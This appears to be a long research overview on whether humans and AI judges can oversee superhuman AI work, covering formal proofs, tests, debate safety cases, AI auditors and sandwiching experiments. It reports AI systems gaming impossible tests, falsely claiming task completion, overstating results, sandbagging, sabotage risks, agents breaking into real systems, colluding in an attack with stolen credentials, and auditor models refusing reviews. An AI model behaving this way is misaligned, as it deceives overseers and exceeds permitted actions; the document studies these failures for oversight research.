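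Another proof of the same hypothesis, a 940-page draft by a human author, Alessandro Masullo, became public on the same day. According to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), readers using AI models reported problems in the draft within hours. AI-assisted evaluation is best at finding errors. If the readers had found none, mathematicians would still have had to work through the 940 pages before accepting the result, whereas they accepted the Lean proof without reading its 17 million lines.

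### Proofs that cover less than people assume

The Riemann hypothesis is an easy case in one respect, because its statement is short and mathematicians agreed on it long ago. Buzzard describes a harder case, the classification of finite simple groups, which is a complete list of the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The company Axiom announced a computer-checked proof of it in October 2026. The file containing the statement draws on over 250,000 lines of an AI-written library, about 5,600 of which hold the definitions that give the statement its meaning. Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have carefully checked the definitions of the "sporadic" groups, the exceptional entries in the list.

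Buzzard thinks the best evidence that the definitions are correct is that the proof succeeded. If someone had defined a sporadic group wrongly, the real group would be missing from the list, so the theorem would be false and could not be proved. The proof is good evidence against a list that is too short, but not against one that is too long, because a definition loose enough to include every group would make the theorem trivially true.

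Sometimes the Lean code does not contain the paper's main theorem. Also in October, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers. Of the 290 results that came with Lean code, Buzzard counts about 38 whose code neither proves nor states the main theorem. One paper claims to settle Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary from partway through the paper. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but a hurried reader could easily have assumed that the code proved the main theorem.

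Software raises the same difficulty more sharply, because a program seldom has a single agreed specification, a precise statement of what an output must satisfy. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, collections of ready-made code that other programs use. Such work used to take years of expert labour for a single system.

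The specifications came from fuzz tests, small programs that feed a library vast numbers of random inputs and watch for crashes. Even after years of running, a fuzz test shows only that the inputs it tried did not cause a crash. The Russian technology site OpenNET explains in *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) that the project automatically converted each test into a formal claim about every input of up to 64 megabytes, and that Claude then proved these claims. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so testing could not have covered them all. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a memory error in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files.

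EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs covering 239 places where a test program calls a library. They establish that, for inputs below the size limit, the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, on a mathematical model of a RISC-V chip running Linux. These guarantees are valuable because attackers often exploit memory errors, but they don't establish that the program's output is correct. An image library that turned every photograph completely black would satisfy them. The proofs also don't cover code that the entry points never reach, or any real chip that behaves differently from the model.

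Better specifications can close some of these gaps. OpenNET reports that Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's code for zlib, a common compression format, conforms to the published standard. An all-black output would fail a specification like that. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026), from a team at Google, goes further with the code behind Signal, a protocol for encrypted messages. It describes proofs of several properties that cryptographers care about, such as forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals today's keys cannot read yesterday's messages. AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof. These rest on specifications and a model of the processor that people have to trust, which total about 26,000 lines, or one for every 250 lines of proof. At a minute a line, a reviewer would need about eleven working weeks to read them.

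Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, wants people to stop saying "formally verified software" and to state which properties of which program they have proved. He notes that even the best-known verified systems, the seL4 operating-system kernel and the CompCert compiler, turned out to have bugs. Readers used to assume that a verified property was worth verifying, because verification was so laborious that only careful specialists did it, and others then reviewed and built on their work. Keles guesses that AI has multiplied the volume of verified software perhaps a thousandfold, far more than those specialists can review.

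### Tests, and what happens when a policy cannot pass them

Tests establish less than proofs do, but people understand them better. A proof about a program covers all inputs, while a bug report concerns only one. Keles is fairly confident when someone tells him they have found a bug, because he can review the report. He is much less confident when someone tells him they have verified a system, because he would struggle to review everything the proof relies on.

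A clean run of tests is harder to interpret than a failure. If a program fails on a share *e* of inputs, the chance that it passes *N* randomly chosen tests is

(1 − *e*)<sup>*N*</sup>.

For *e* = 0.1% and *N* = 3,000 this is about 5%, so after 3,000 passes an evaluator can be fairly sure that the program fails on fewer than one input in a thousand. The calculation holds only for inputs that resemble the tests. An attacker will search for the rare inputs that fail, as the adversary did with KataGo, and a policy trained on a fixed set of tests may learn to do well only on those tests.

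The policy can also cheat. It might write a program that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers, or it might edit the tests. Developers can measure how often this happens by setting impossible tasks. These have no honest solution, so any pass must be a cheat, and nobody has to judge the quality of the code. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* cites figures that two developers reported in 2026. On impossible coding tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed in 29% of samples that it had completed the task. These percentages don't show which model is more honest, because the first counts attempts to cheat and the second counts false reports. Both models have successors, whose rates may differ.

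Bowkis and colleagues add that such behaviour seems to get worse as tasks get harder. Even at a constant rate of cheating, a pass means less on hard tasks. Let *a* be the share of tasks that a policy solves honestly, and *h* the chance that it gets a false pass on a task it can't solve. Then the share of passes that are false is

(1 − *a*)*h* / [*a* + (1 − *a*)*h*].

With *h* at 45%, about 5% of passes are false if the policy can solve nine tasks in ten, 31% if it can solve half of them, and 80% if it can solve one in ten. These figures are too high for Claude Opus 4.7, because they assume that every attempt to cheat succeeds and that the model cheats as often on tasks that are merely too hard for it as on impossible ones. But they show why a test suite that works well for routine programming may be unreliable on tasks at the edge of a policy's ability, where people are least able to check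 the code themselves.

Developers can reduce cheating by keeping some tests secret and preventing the policy from editing the others. Neither measure helps if nobody thought to test for the fault. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) deals with software that breaks implicit rules about how it should work. For example, an online shop might let a customer use the same voucher twice. Automated tools rarely detect such bugs because they look for crashes and similar failures. The researchers tried four ways of using language models to find these bugs, and the simplest worked best. This approach still requires judgement, because someone has to decide whether the rule the model inferred is really one of the shop's rules.

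### Experiments on research methods

Research proposals were among the hardest things to judge in advance, and AI models did badly at it. When a proposed method has a measurable effect, evaluators can test it instead of judging the argument for it. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) had AI agents at Anthropic develop methods to reduce ten kinds of failure in small open models, including deception and sycophancy. They scored the methods on safety benchmarks and held-out checks. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced human researchers. Because the methods were scored on their results, the agents gained nothing by making their ideas sound promising.

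The held-back checks are essential when agents can try a great many methods. Suppose a hundred methods all have no effect, and each benchmark score includes some random error. The best-scoring method will then seem to improve the score by about 2.5 times the typical size of that error. A fresh measurement will show that the improvement isn't real. It will also show when a method works only on the original benchmark's questions.

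In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Epoch AI (2026) asked AI models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen, and let them spend thousands of dollars on experiments. It measured how much of the human method's improvement over ordinary training each new method achieved. If ordinary training scored 40 on a test and the human method scored 60, for example, a new method that scored 43 would have achieved 15% of the improvement. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15%, and Claude Fable 5's achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated the results. A judge who had only the write-ups would have overrated both methods, and an assistant would have needed to rerun the experiments to correct the judge's opinion.

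The two studies differ on how good AI researchers are, but they support the same conclusion about judging them. Both judged the agents' work by a score the agents did not control, regardless of anyone's opinion of it. It is still unclear how much such a score means. A method that improves a small model's score on a test of deception may make the model more honest, or may only teach it to recognise tests of deception. The method may also fail on a model a thousand times larger. Running the same benchmark again cannot resolve either uncertainty.

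Bowkis and colleagues similarly argue that tasks that look clear-cut can still depend on judgement. An agent that searches for dangerous behaviour in another model produces a definite count of failures, but it first has to choose which behaviours to look for, build situations that might provoke them, interpret what the model did and decide how to present it. Trusting the count therefore requires trusting all of those choices.

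### Who checks the specification

*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes how the head of Claude Code at Anthropic had a model translate part of the company's own software into Lean. A couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of fixes. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a company that sells verification, expect formal models of software to be worth building even without a complete proof, because programmers can test real code against them. But they maintain that an exercise like this finds bugs without showing that the code is correct, and that the bottleneck has moved from writing proofs to deciding what to prove.

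That may still be a good trade for the judge. The amount a person must read to know what a proof claims varies a great deal, but it is always far less than the proof:

| Subject | What people must read or trust, besides the checker |
|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | One short statement and Mathlib's definitions |
| Riemann hypothesis and its generalisation | Twenty-odd lines and Mathlib's definitions |
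| Classification of finite simple groups | About 5,600 lines of definitions, and Mathlib's |
| Hodge conjecture (statement only, no proof) | Over 10,000 lines, and Mathlib's definitions |
| Security of Signal's code | About 26,000 lines of specifications and processor model |

Assistants can also help check the specification, and their critiques of it are often easy to confirm. To show that the no-crash specification is too weak, an assistant could write an image library that turns every picture black and prove that it passes. Anyone who saw the black pictures would agree that the specification was missing something. The judge then adds a requirement, and the assistant looks for the next gap. As with bugs in code, failing to find another gap doesn't show that there is none, but the assistant has to search only thousands of lines of specification instead of what might be millions of lines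 of code.

Gholinejad (2026), in *Superintelligent Software Engineering*, proposes to organise whole software projects in this way. Much of what makes a change right is in neither the code nor the tests, such as why a program retries a request only three times, or in which unit another team records a price. People would write down and approve these decisions, which are short and fairly few, and machines would check every change against them. His model of why this is necessary supposes that a policy makes *r* changes a week, that each relies on *k* recorded facts, and that each fact has a chance *u* of being out of date. If people review a share *v* of the changes and catch an affected one with probability *d*, the number that escape is

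*r* [1 − (1 − *u*)<sup>*k*</sup>] (1 − *vd*).

Suppose each change depends on five facts, each fact has a 5% chance of being out of date, and reviewers catch 80% of the affected changes they read. A team that reads all of 100 changes a week would let through between four and five affected ones. If the policy makes 1,000 changes a week and the team still reads 100, about 208 would get through. An automatic check that covered all 1,000 and caught 90% of the affected ones would let through about 23. These values are illustrative, and Gholinejad has not measured whether his system works. He also acknowledges its main weakness, which is that a change will pass if it agrees with a record that is wrong.

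Translation is a further problem, because people state the goal in ordinary language and a policy or another model will usually write the formal version. In the Signal project, a person guided the agent that wrote the specifications, and other agents' proofs counted only if they met the approved version. Without that separation, a system that wrote both the specification and the code could settle for a weak specification, like the author who typed *a* < 0. Yet the person who approves the translation has to read formal language well enough to spot such an error, and few people can. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) are enthusiastic about AI-written proofs but warn that a rush to formalise everything would be more likely to do lasting damage than good. Later theorems build on earlier definitions, so many theorems can come to depend on a bad definition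 before anyone reads it.

Many goals are too indefinite to translate into a formal specification. Keles compares software to a car. The database is like the engine, which engineers can specify exactly, and the user interface is like the seat, which has to suit people's bodies and tastes. One can prove particular facts about a seat, but no formula defines a good one. An economic plan is even harder to specify. If the requirement were to raise average income within ten years, a policy trained to meet it would get full credit for a plan that did so by ruining the economy in the eleventh year. Adding requirements helps only as long as people can think of what might go wrong, or recognise it when an assistant shows them.

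Proofs, tests and experiments cannot check for dangerous properties, for a different reason. Nobody can responsibly run the experiment that would settle whether a capable AI system would turn against its operators. A proof would need a formal definition of turning against someone and a model of the people and institutions involved, and any error in that model would undermine the guarantee. Safety researchers therefore have to rely on indirect measures. Bowkis and colleagues contrast this with research that makes AI more capable, where the property of interest is usually easy to measure, so agents can try something, score it and try again. If AI systems need automatic checks to do reliable research, they will speed up work on capabilities more readily than work on whether the resulting systems are safe.

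## Judging full quality or catching only the worst failures

Indirect measures of danger may be good enough if the judge only has to catch the worst outputs. So far the judge has had to evaluate all of the policy's work correctly, which requires both ranking and detection. *Ranking* means ordering outputs correctly across the whole range of quality, even when they are better than anything a person could produce. *Detection* means picking out the few outputs that would do grave harm. The judge sets a level of harm in advance and decides only whether each output would reach it.

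To train a superhuman policy to do its best, developers need a judge that can rank its outputs by quality. Suppose the policy can design two safe bridges, one of which would cost 20% less to maintain for reasons no engineer can follow. If the judge scores them equally, training won't favour the cheaper one. After many such ties, the policy may stop improving at about the level where the judge can no longer tell designs apart. This wastes money but hurts nobody, whereas people may die if the judge fails to notice that a bridge would collapse.

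### Why detection might survive a wider gap

Ranking outputs by quality gets harder as the policy improves, because the judge has to compare better and better work. A judge that only has to catch the worst failures faces the same question however capable the policy is, such as whether a program would wipe a hospital's records.

Detection also tolerates most mistakes in judging quality. A ranking of 1,000 outputs implies an order for each of 499,500 pairs, while a detector only classifies each of the 1,000 outputs as a severe failure or not. It doesn't need to distinguish a dull essay from a brilliant one, since neither is a severe failure.

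One serious flaw, once confirmed, is enough to reject an output. To say which of two economic plans is better, a judge has to weigh all the strengths and weaknesses of both, but a judge who confirms that a plan would bankrupt the pension system can reject it without weighing the rest. The judge only has to verify a true claim about one weakness, which is the use of critiques that Christiano defended against Wentworth. If the judge rejects a sound plan by mistake, the policy can write another. The judge can let lesser faults through, such as a slow function in a program, because programmers can repair them later.

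If the only human feedback a policy gets is "no disaster found", it has no incentive to do excellent work. Developers would have to use proofs, tests and experiments to get excellent work where those exist, and accept less than the policy's best elsewhere. That may be acceptable to someone who only wants an AI system to do useful alignment research under supervision.

### When many bad actions are needed, and when one is enough

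How much a missed failure matters depends on the setting in which the policy acts. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), Buhl, Pfau and colleagues adopt Christiano's 2021 distinction between low-stakes settings, where a few decisions can do only a little damage, and high-stakes settings, where a few, or even one, can be catastrophic.

A safety case is a step-by-step argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. Buhl and colleagues' case concerns a slightly superhuman agent that does AI research inside the company that built it. Developers send research questions to a data centre with no outside connection. The agent works there for perhaps 12 hours, replacing one or two weeks of human labour, and sends back something like a research paper. The developers then reset the data centre. The main danger the paper analyses is that the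 agent will sabotage the work by deliberately producing false research.

Developers train the agent through debate and keep training it while it works, so that debate tests every action and regular retraining corrects bad habits. The argument then needs four claims:

- Training has taught the agent to play the debate game well.
- An agent that plays well gives wrong answers in at most a small share of cases.
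- Continued training keeps that share below some limit ε during use.
- An agent with error rate ε cannot cause unacceptable harm.

The fourth claim does not rely on ranking the agent's work. Since nobody can tell which errors remain, Buhl and colleagues assume that each one does as much harm as a malicious, highly competent system could cause. They then ask how many bad actions successful sabotage would take, and call this number *Z*.

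A hypothetical example shows why *Z* matters. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions per run and each has a 0.1% chance of being bad, so it takes one bad action per run on average. If errors are independent and sabotage requires ten bad actions, the chance of sabotage in a run is about one in nine million. If sabotage requires only one bad action, the chance is 63%.

Independence does most of the work in the first figure. An agent that behaved perfectly in nine runs out of ten, and took ten bad actions in the other, would have the same average error rate and a 10% chance of sabotage per run. If developers know only the average, all they can conclude for *n* actions is that

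P(sabotage) ≤ *n*ε / *Z*.

Buhl and colleagues propose safeguards against coordinated errors. Resetting the data centre is meant to stop bad actions from adding up across runs, though they note that the agent might interfere with the reset, or that copies of one system might coordinate without communicating. A separately trained checker also debates each finished paper several times, and developers use the paper only if it passes every time. Misleading but technically true statements might still pass individually and do harm together.

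In a high-stakes setting, the third and fourth claims fail. The fourth fails by definition, and the third fails because retraining after a catastrophe is too late, so developers need another reason to believe that the agent will behave in deployment as it did in training. Buhl and colleagues suggest holding the debate over candidate actions before the agent acts. They also find it plausible that human judges err less often when a failure is more severe, which would leave only minor errors undetected. The case for detection depends heavily on that guess, and they offer no evidence for it. They conclude that the whole argument "is not strong with current techniques", and that the most dangerous superhuman systems probably won't be in low-stakes settings. They hope that earlier systems, used carefully, will help to make later ones safe.

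A method from Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, shows what a guarantee can look like when failures are survivable. Several weak overseers score each action the agent proposes, and also score a cautious baseline, such as doing nothing. The overseers don't need to understand the agent's goals or agree on what it should do. The system adds up how far their scores for an action differ from their scores for the baseline, multiplies the total by a caution level λ, and subtracts the result from the agent's own score for the action. It then takes the action with the highest remaining score. After each action, λ changes by

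η(ℓ − α),

where ℓ is 1 if the action did harm and 0 if it didn't, α is the failure rate that people are willing to tolerate, and η sets the size of the adjustment. With α at 1%, a single failure raises λ by as much as 99 safe actions lower it. In the long run the failure rate settles at or below α, even if an adversary chooses the situations, provided that the baseline is safe. In tests on software problems, weak overseers kept a stronger agent with deliberately bad aims close to the target rate.

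Catching only the worst failures is attractive because the overseers can be much less capable than the agent. But someone has to see each failure when it happens, and the system learns caution only by failing. If a failure causes irreversible harm, there may be no later chance to be more careful.

### Ten disasters in 100,000 outputs

Rarity makes detection expensive even for a good reviewer. Suppose that 10 of a policy's 100,000 outputs are disastrous, and that a reviewer catches 90% of disasters and raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless outputs. The reviewer catches 9 disasters, but also raises about 1,000 false alarms. If π is the share of outputs that are disastrous, *d* the share of disasters caught and *f* the rate of false alarms, the share of alarms that are real is

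π*d* / [π*d* + (1 − π)*f*],

or 0.9% here. At half an hour per alarm, people would spend about 500 hours to find 9 disasters, and after a hundred false alarms in a row they would probably stop reading carefully.

The rate of false alarms might fall to 0.01% if an alarm counted only when the assistant had named a specific flaw and someone or something had confirmed it. There would then be about 19 alarms, 9 of them real, and people could spend a whole day on each. But requiring confirmation also discards true alarms that nobody can verify. If people could confirm only 60% of the disasters that the assistant found, the number caught would fall from 9 to 5 or 6.

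Real AI reviewers are closer to the expensive end. In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) had recent models look for misbehaviour in records of AI agents that METR's reviewers had labelled by hand. When they wrongly flagged 5% of the harmless records, the best models caught nearly all the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging, in which a model hides what it can do. The table applies those sandbagging rates to the invented example.

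| Reviewer | Disasters caught, out of 10 | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90%, with 1% false alarms | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| Catches 90%, with 0.01% false alarms | 9 | 10 | 47% |
| The same, but people can confirm only 60% of what it catches | 5.4 | 10 | 35% |
| Catches 80%, with 5% false alarms | 8 | 5,000 | 0.16% |

Hall and Thompson conclude that AI auditors are extremely useful for estimating how common bad behaviour is, but don't seem feasible where it is vital to catch nearly every case. Estimating is easier because the expected false alarms can be subtracted. If 10% of records contain misbehaviour, a reviewer that catches 80% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones will flag 12.5% of all records, well above the 5% it would flag if all were harmless. Even the estimate fails when disasters are very rare. If 0.01% of outputs are disastrous,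 the same reviewer flags 5.0075% of them, and a tiny error in its assumed false-alarm rate would hide the difference. Two of the models Hall and Thompson wanted to test, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, also refused to review the records when given METR's original instructions.

Anthropic had to search for rare failures on a much larger scale in 2026. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. An initial search of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents, but it had left out a set of transcripts from other runs with internet access. Staff noticed the gap while assembling material for METR and found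 the fourth incident in those transcripts.

The company then searched about 481 million transcripts in two stages. A first scan flagged 9.2 million, or about 2%, for signs of internet access such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. If Claude had raised false alarms on 1% of the transcripts it reviewed, people would have had 92,000 false alarms to examine, and at 0.01% they would still have had 920.

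The reviewer never saw the transcripts, so better judgement would not have helped find the fourth incident sooner. Finding four known incidents again is also little evidence of how many unknown ones a search would miss, because a search that missed half of all such incidents would still find all four one time in sixteen.

Reducing false alarms doesn't reduce the number of disasters the reviewer misses. If the reviewer in the example has an independent 90% chance of catching each of ten disasters, it has a 65% chance of missing at least one. Lowering that to 5% would require a 99.5% chance of catching each disaster. A 90% catch rate may be enough for a company that can survive one bad output in 100,000, but it is a poor defence where a single bad output is enough to cause a catastrophe.

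### Disasters that look like good work

Detecting the worst failures may get harder as the policy improves, even if the question put to the judge stays the same. Suppose a policy writes a 300-page treatment protocol for a hospital, and one dose is ten times too high. The error is a single digit, but a pharmacist can confirm it at once. Now suppose the dose is right for most patients but fatal to those with a gene that nobody has yet connected with the drug. To reject this protocol, the judge would have to confirm a new medical discovery. It would face the full difficulty of judging superhuman work, even though it is asking only whether the protocol would kill people.

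KataGo's defeats had the same character, because its positions looked excellent to the strongest player available until almost the end.

A judge much less capable than the policy it evaluates is most likely to catch a disaster that has a feature the judge can recognise, such as a dose above a known limit or a program that contacts an outside computer without permission. People can forbid such actions without predicting their consequences. These rules will block some harmless work, and they won't stop a harm that uses only permitted actions.

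Rare failures also provide too little data to measure how good a detector is. A reviewer that caught 9 out of 10 known disasters might have a true catch rate anywhere from about 55% to above 99%. By the same arithmetic as for passed tests, showing that disasters occur in fewer than 1 in 10,000 outputs takes about 30,000 outputs without one, and only works if someone would have recognised a disaster among them.

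Researchers make up for the shortage with artificial cases. Most of the sandbagging in the records that Hall and Thompson used came from models instructed to sabotage their tasks. The researchers then removed mentions of those instructions from the models' written reasoning. Such cases can show that a reviewer notices staged sabotage, but sabotage that nobody asked for may look different.

With so few real cases, a broken detector can also go unnoticed, because a working one would rarely raise an alert either. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap, unnoticed at the time, in the classifiers that guard against chemical and biological misuse.

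### Deciding whether a model is safe

In September 2026, OpenAI made a decision based on detecting serious failures rather than judging full quality. It had planned an October release for GPT-6.1 Astra, a model expected to be much better than its predecessor at working without human help. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the company confirmed it would not release the model because it fell short on safety. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that the model had disregarded instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks.

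OpenAI could decide to hold the model back without knowing how good its best work was. A few observed failures were enough, and the decision was easy to reverse if the tests had been too strict. With GPT-4o in 2025, some testers had only a vague unease to weigh against favourable user ratings, and that is easier to set aside than specific failures. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. When a model passes, evaluators face the harder question of what the tests could have missed.

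In a safety assessment, a subtle error can be a grave failure. If ten studies share one false assumption, for example, an assessment might put a risk at 1 in 59,000 when it is really 5%. That assessment contains no dangerous instructions and may look like careful work, so a judge has to decide whether the probability is right to catch the error. A detector meant to catch only grave failures would therefore still need the fine judgement it was supposed to make unnecessary.

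Outside evaluators tested such an assessment in 2026. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that the risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment was low, whereas the company's previous report had rated it "very low". The argument relies on a chain of claims, including that the models probably lack strong abilities to act covertly, that severe misalignment across many situations is very unlikely to have escaped the company's tests, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm if a model were misaligned. The report treats reversible and irreversible threats separately, similar to the distinction between low and high stakes, and includes Claude's review of the assessment.

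In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published by METR in October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because the safeguards or alignment training had worked. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their review was fairly brief and relied entirely on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but made no redactions.

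So the reviewers accepted the verdict while doubting much of the argument for it. A model that is too weak to cause a catastrophe is safe even if nobody can tell what it is trying to do. Limited capability is therefore an excellent reason for confidence in today's models, but it won't apply to a superhuman policy. As models improve, such verdicts will depend more on the parts of the argument that Jurkovic and colleagues trusted least.

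A second review shows that judging whether a model has crossed a threshold is not always easier than judging a matter of degree. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined whether AI was speeding up AI research dangerously. METR, which had extensive access to private data, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. According to ai.rud.is, the best task-based tests in this area had saturated, meaning that models scored too close to the maximum for the tests to distinguish them. Early-warning thresholds are useful because developers set them where a model will cross before it becomes dangerous. Yes-or-no questions are easy when most cases are far from the line, but a steadily improving model must at some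 point be close to such a threshold.

### Ten thousand novels' worth of transcripts

Investigating a disaster should be a favourable case for AI help, because investigators already know that something went wrong and only have to find out what. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that the company had meant to keep apart began to communicate, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' conduct.

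The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, which Semafor estimates were together as long as 10,000 typical novels. At a novel a day, one person would need 27 years to read them. The investigators therefore left most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, at a cost of roughly $400,000 in computing credits. They judged that the work would have been completely infeasible in the available time without AI, but also described their AI assistants as "often-unreliable".

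Some of the assistants' mistakes were ordinary. One overlooked a large amount of data when it prepared a figure, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. Together, the assistants wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis that often failed to highlight the most important findings, so the investigators had a second large body of text to search.

The assistants also misjudged the seriousness of what the agents had done, and often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, and the assistant that summarised the episode did not explicitly say that this was malicious and deceptive. A second assistant, asked to review the episode, suggested that the first might have *overstated* the concern, partly because other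 agents had approved the action.

People who looked at the episode easily saw what was wrong with using stolen credentials, so the flaw was verifiable, but the assistants did not present it as a flaw. Their similarity to the agents under investigation may have contributed, since GPT-5.6 Sol was also the model behind about 5% of the attackers. METR noticed no case of an assistant lying in its analysis, but was not confident that it would have detected one. It thought better instructions could reduce some of the problems, and that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors.

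Such investigations may become harder. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaviour are weakening in recent systems.

The investigators could still check some things without trusting the assistants' judgement. To estimate how complete their records were, they drew 100 messages at random and tried to trace each to the transcript of the agent that wrote it. The results gave them good reason to think their records included the agents responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages. Spot checks work well for learning about most of the messages, but they rarely find a disaster. A random sample of 100 from the 100,000 outputs in the earlier example would have a 1% chance of including any of the ten disastrous ones, and people would have to examine about 26,000 to have a 95% chance.

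## How to measure whether oversight keeps pace

Researchers need ground truth to measure how often assisted judges are right, but usually nobody can supply it for superhuman work. If reviewers approve 900 of a policy's 1,000 treatment plans, researchers can count the approvals but can't tell whether 5 or 500 of the approved plans are wrong.

Experts' verdicts are a poor replacement once the work is beyond the experts. On yes-or-no questions, let the judge be right with probability *j* and the experts with probability *e*, and suppose that their errors are unrelated. The judge then agrees with the experts on a share

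*je* + (1 − *j*)(1 − *e*)

of the questions. If the experts are right 90% of the time, a judge who never errs scores 90%, while one who makes all the same mistakes as the experts scores 100%. On research proposals, where Baig and colleagues estimate that experts agree with one another only 77% of the time, a very high score would be hard to interpret. Researchers therefore test judges on tasks whose answers they can get in some other way, and hope that the results carry over.

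### Experts above, non-experts below

The oldest of these methods is sandwiching, which Cotra proposed in 2021. Researchers choose a task at which a model beats non-experts but not experts. The non-experts then try to get reliable work out of the model, with no help from the experts or their writings. The experts check the result only after the non-experts are satisfied with it. This puts the non-experts in the position everyone would be in with a superhuman policy, except that the experts can tell them afterwards whether they succeeded.

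Samuel Bowman and colleagues at Anthropic ran a simplified version in 2022, using existing answer keys instead of specialists. People answered multiple-choice questions, first while chatting with a language model however they liked and later without it. The questions came from MMLU, which is drawn largely from practice exams, and QuALITY, which has questions about stories of about 5,000 words. People had only five minutes to read each story.

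| | Exam questions | Long stories |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, at its best | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

With the model's help, people closed 55% of the gap between their unaided score and the experts' score on the exam questions, and 63% on the stories. But they could have closed some of that gap by copying the model. A better measure of what people contributed is how much of the gap between the model's own best score and the experts' score they closed. This was 40% on the exam questions and 37% on the stories, which is still a considerable improvement.

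Their confidence on the exam questions rose from 54% to 80%, faster than their accuracy. They went from slightly underconfident without the model to slightly overconfident with it. The group's combined answer had the maximum possible confidence, 99%, on 84 exam questions, but it was right on only 81% of them.

Bowman and colleagues list several reasons not to rely on the result. They revealed the correct answer after each question, so participants never had to work out whether their method was reliable, which is much of the difficulty with a superhuman policy. They also excluded two of the ten participants, who had outscored the model without help, at 84% and 89%. The sandwiching design requires unaided participants to do worse than the model, but excluding these two removed the people whom assistance was least likely to help.

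Sandwiching also requires specialists who are more capable than the model to judge the results. As models overtake specialists, fewer tasks meet this requirement, and the method doesn't test for errors that all the specialists share.

### Weaker models as judges

If nobody is clearly better than the best model, experimenters can use a weaker judge instead. *Automatic Sandwiching* (Pung and Mukobi, 2023) proposed an early version in which a model replaces the human participants. A weak model is inexpensive to run and can judge the same outputs under many procedures, so researchers can measure accuracy across many capability gaps instead of one. The results may not apply to people, however. A model judge has often learned from much the same text as the policy, so it may share blind spots that a person lacks, and an argument that persuades it may not persuade a person.

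Such experiments still need an answer key. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) provides one for medicine, mathematics, science, programming and the constructed language Lojban. Its five datasets contain long solutions that experts have either confirmed as correct or marked with specific errors. Researchers can therefore check whether a judge rejected a solution for the right reason, since a judge who rejects half of all solutions at random will catch about half of the flawed ones without understanding them.

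The hardest part of the collection contains arguments that reach the right verdict on a program through faulty reasoning. The best model identified the fault in 40% of these arguments and human experts in 26%, but the experts agreed with one another so little that some of the faults may be matters of opinion. On adversarially chosen medical questions, the best model identified 80% of the errors and a single clinician identified 34%. Several clinicians produced the answer key together, so a panel might have done better than one. Still, the best models matched or beat the human experts on most of the datasets where the two were compared. The datasets remain useful for sandwiching a middling model between a weak judge and the answer key, but they are less useful for measuring how well humans can judge the newest models.

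Planted errors have another weakness, which Recchia and colleagues acknowledge. People plant errors they can think of, whereas a policy trained against a judge keeps whatever errors that judge misses. Good results on planted errors may therefore overstate how well a judge would catch the errors of a policy trained against it.

The result also depends on whether a study measures the errors people notice or the verdicts they reach. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI judge's assessments of teaching videos. They caught 44% of the errors planted in some of the assessments and raised false alarms on 10% of the correct ones. But their verdicts barely improved, since they changed their own ratings in 21% of cases with a planted error and 17% of cases where the AI was correct.

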